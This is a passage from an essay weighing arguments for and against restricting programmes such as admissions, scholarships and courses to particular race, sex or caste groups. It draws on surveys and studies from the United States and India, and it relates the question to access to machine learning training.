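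### The argument over eligibility by group

Opponents of group eligibility argue that programmes should treat applicants equally. A poor white student rejected because of his race had no part in excluding anyone, and neither did a man who can't apply for a women's scholarship. Many Americans share this view of university admissions. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 50% disapproved of selective colleges considering race and 33% approved. Such schemes may therefore lack public support, though polls can't determine whether they are fair.

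Group eligibility may also stigmatise the people it helps. Heilman, Block and Lucas (1992), in *Presumed Incompetent?*, gave students the file of a newly hired employee. The students rated a woman as less competent when the file labelled her an affirmative action hire. The risk is probably greatest in hiring, where colleagues may think the new employee took a better candidate's job. A few months of mentoring before someone applies is much less visible to colleagues.

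Another objection is that race and sex are crude measures of disadvantage. Massey, Mooney and colleagues (2007) found that immigrants and their children made up 27% of Black students at selective American colleges, but 13% of all Black Americans of that age. If the aim is to make up for slavery and segregation in the United States, much of the benefit goes to families who did not live through them, although they may still face discrimination.

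Evidence from India is more favourable to targeting. Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2010), in *Affirmative Action in Education*, compared applicants near the cut-off for engineering colleges in one state. Lower-caste students who got in because of reserved places came from poorer backgrounds than the upper-caste students they displaced. Admission raised the lower-caste students' earnings, but apparently by less than the displaced students lost.

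Supporters argue that treating everyone alike at the point of entry preserves earlier unfairness. The American hiring experiments found a racial gap in callbacks, so two people with the same ability may have very different work histories by the time they apply for a course. Some American universities admitted no women until the 1970s or later, and men who graduated from them before then may still hold senior posts.

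Researchers disagree about whether racial preferences in admissions help the students who receive them. Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz (2016) estimated that less-prepared minority students at the University of California's top campuses would have been more likely to finish a science degree at a less selective campus. Bleemer (2022) found that after California banned racial preferences at its public universities, Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants went to less selective colleges and fewer of them earned degrees, including in science and technology. Bleemer's study is better evidence about the effects of a ban because he followed applicants through one instead of predicting how they would have done at other campuses.

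Another argument for group eligibility is that the alternatives are weak. Reardon, Baker and colleagues (2018) simulated college admissions and found that preferences based on family income and education were unlikely to produce as much racial diversity as preferences based on race. Preferences based on income would not change the balance between men and women.

A preference can also bring in able people who would otherwise stay away. Niederle, Segal and Vesterlund (2013), in *How Costly Is Diversity?*, ran paid arithmetic contests and required that women make up at least half of the winners. Many high-performing women who had avoided competing then entered, so the rule lowered the winners' performance only slightly. The result may not carry over to careers in machine learning, which last far longer than a laboratory contest and depend on much more than willingness to compete.

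Recruitment messages might achieve some of this without excluding anyone. A course open to everyone could use the kind of message that drew more women to the coding course in Peru and Mexico. However, the researchers tested it only on women, so its effect on men is unknown.
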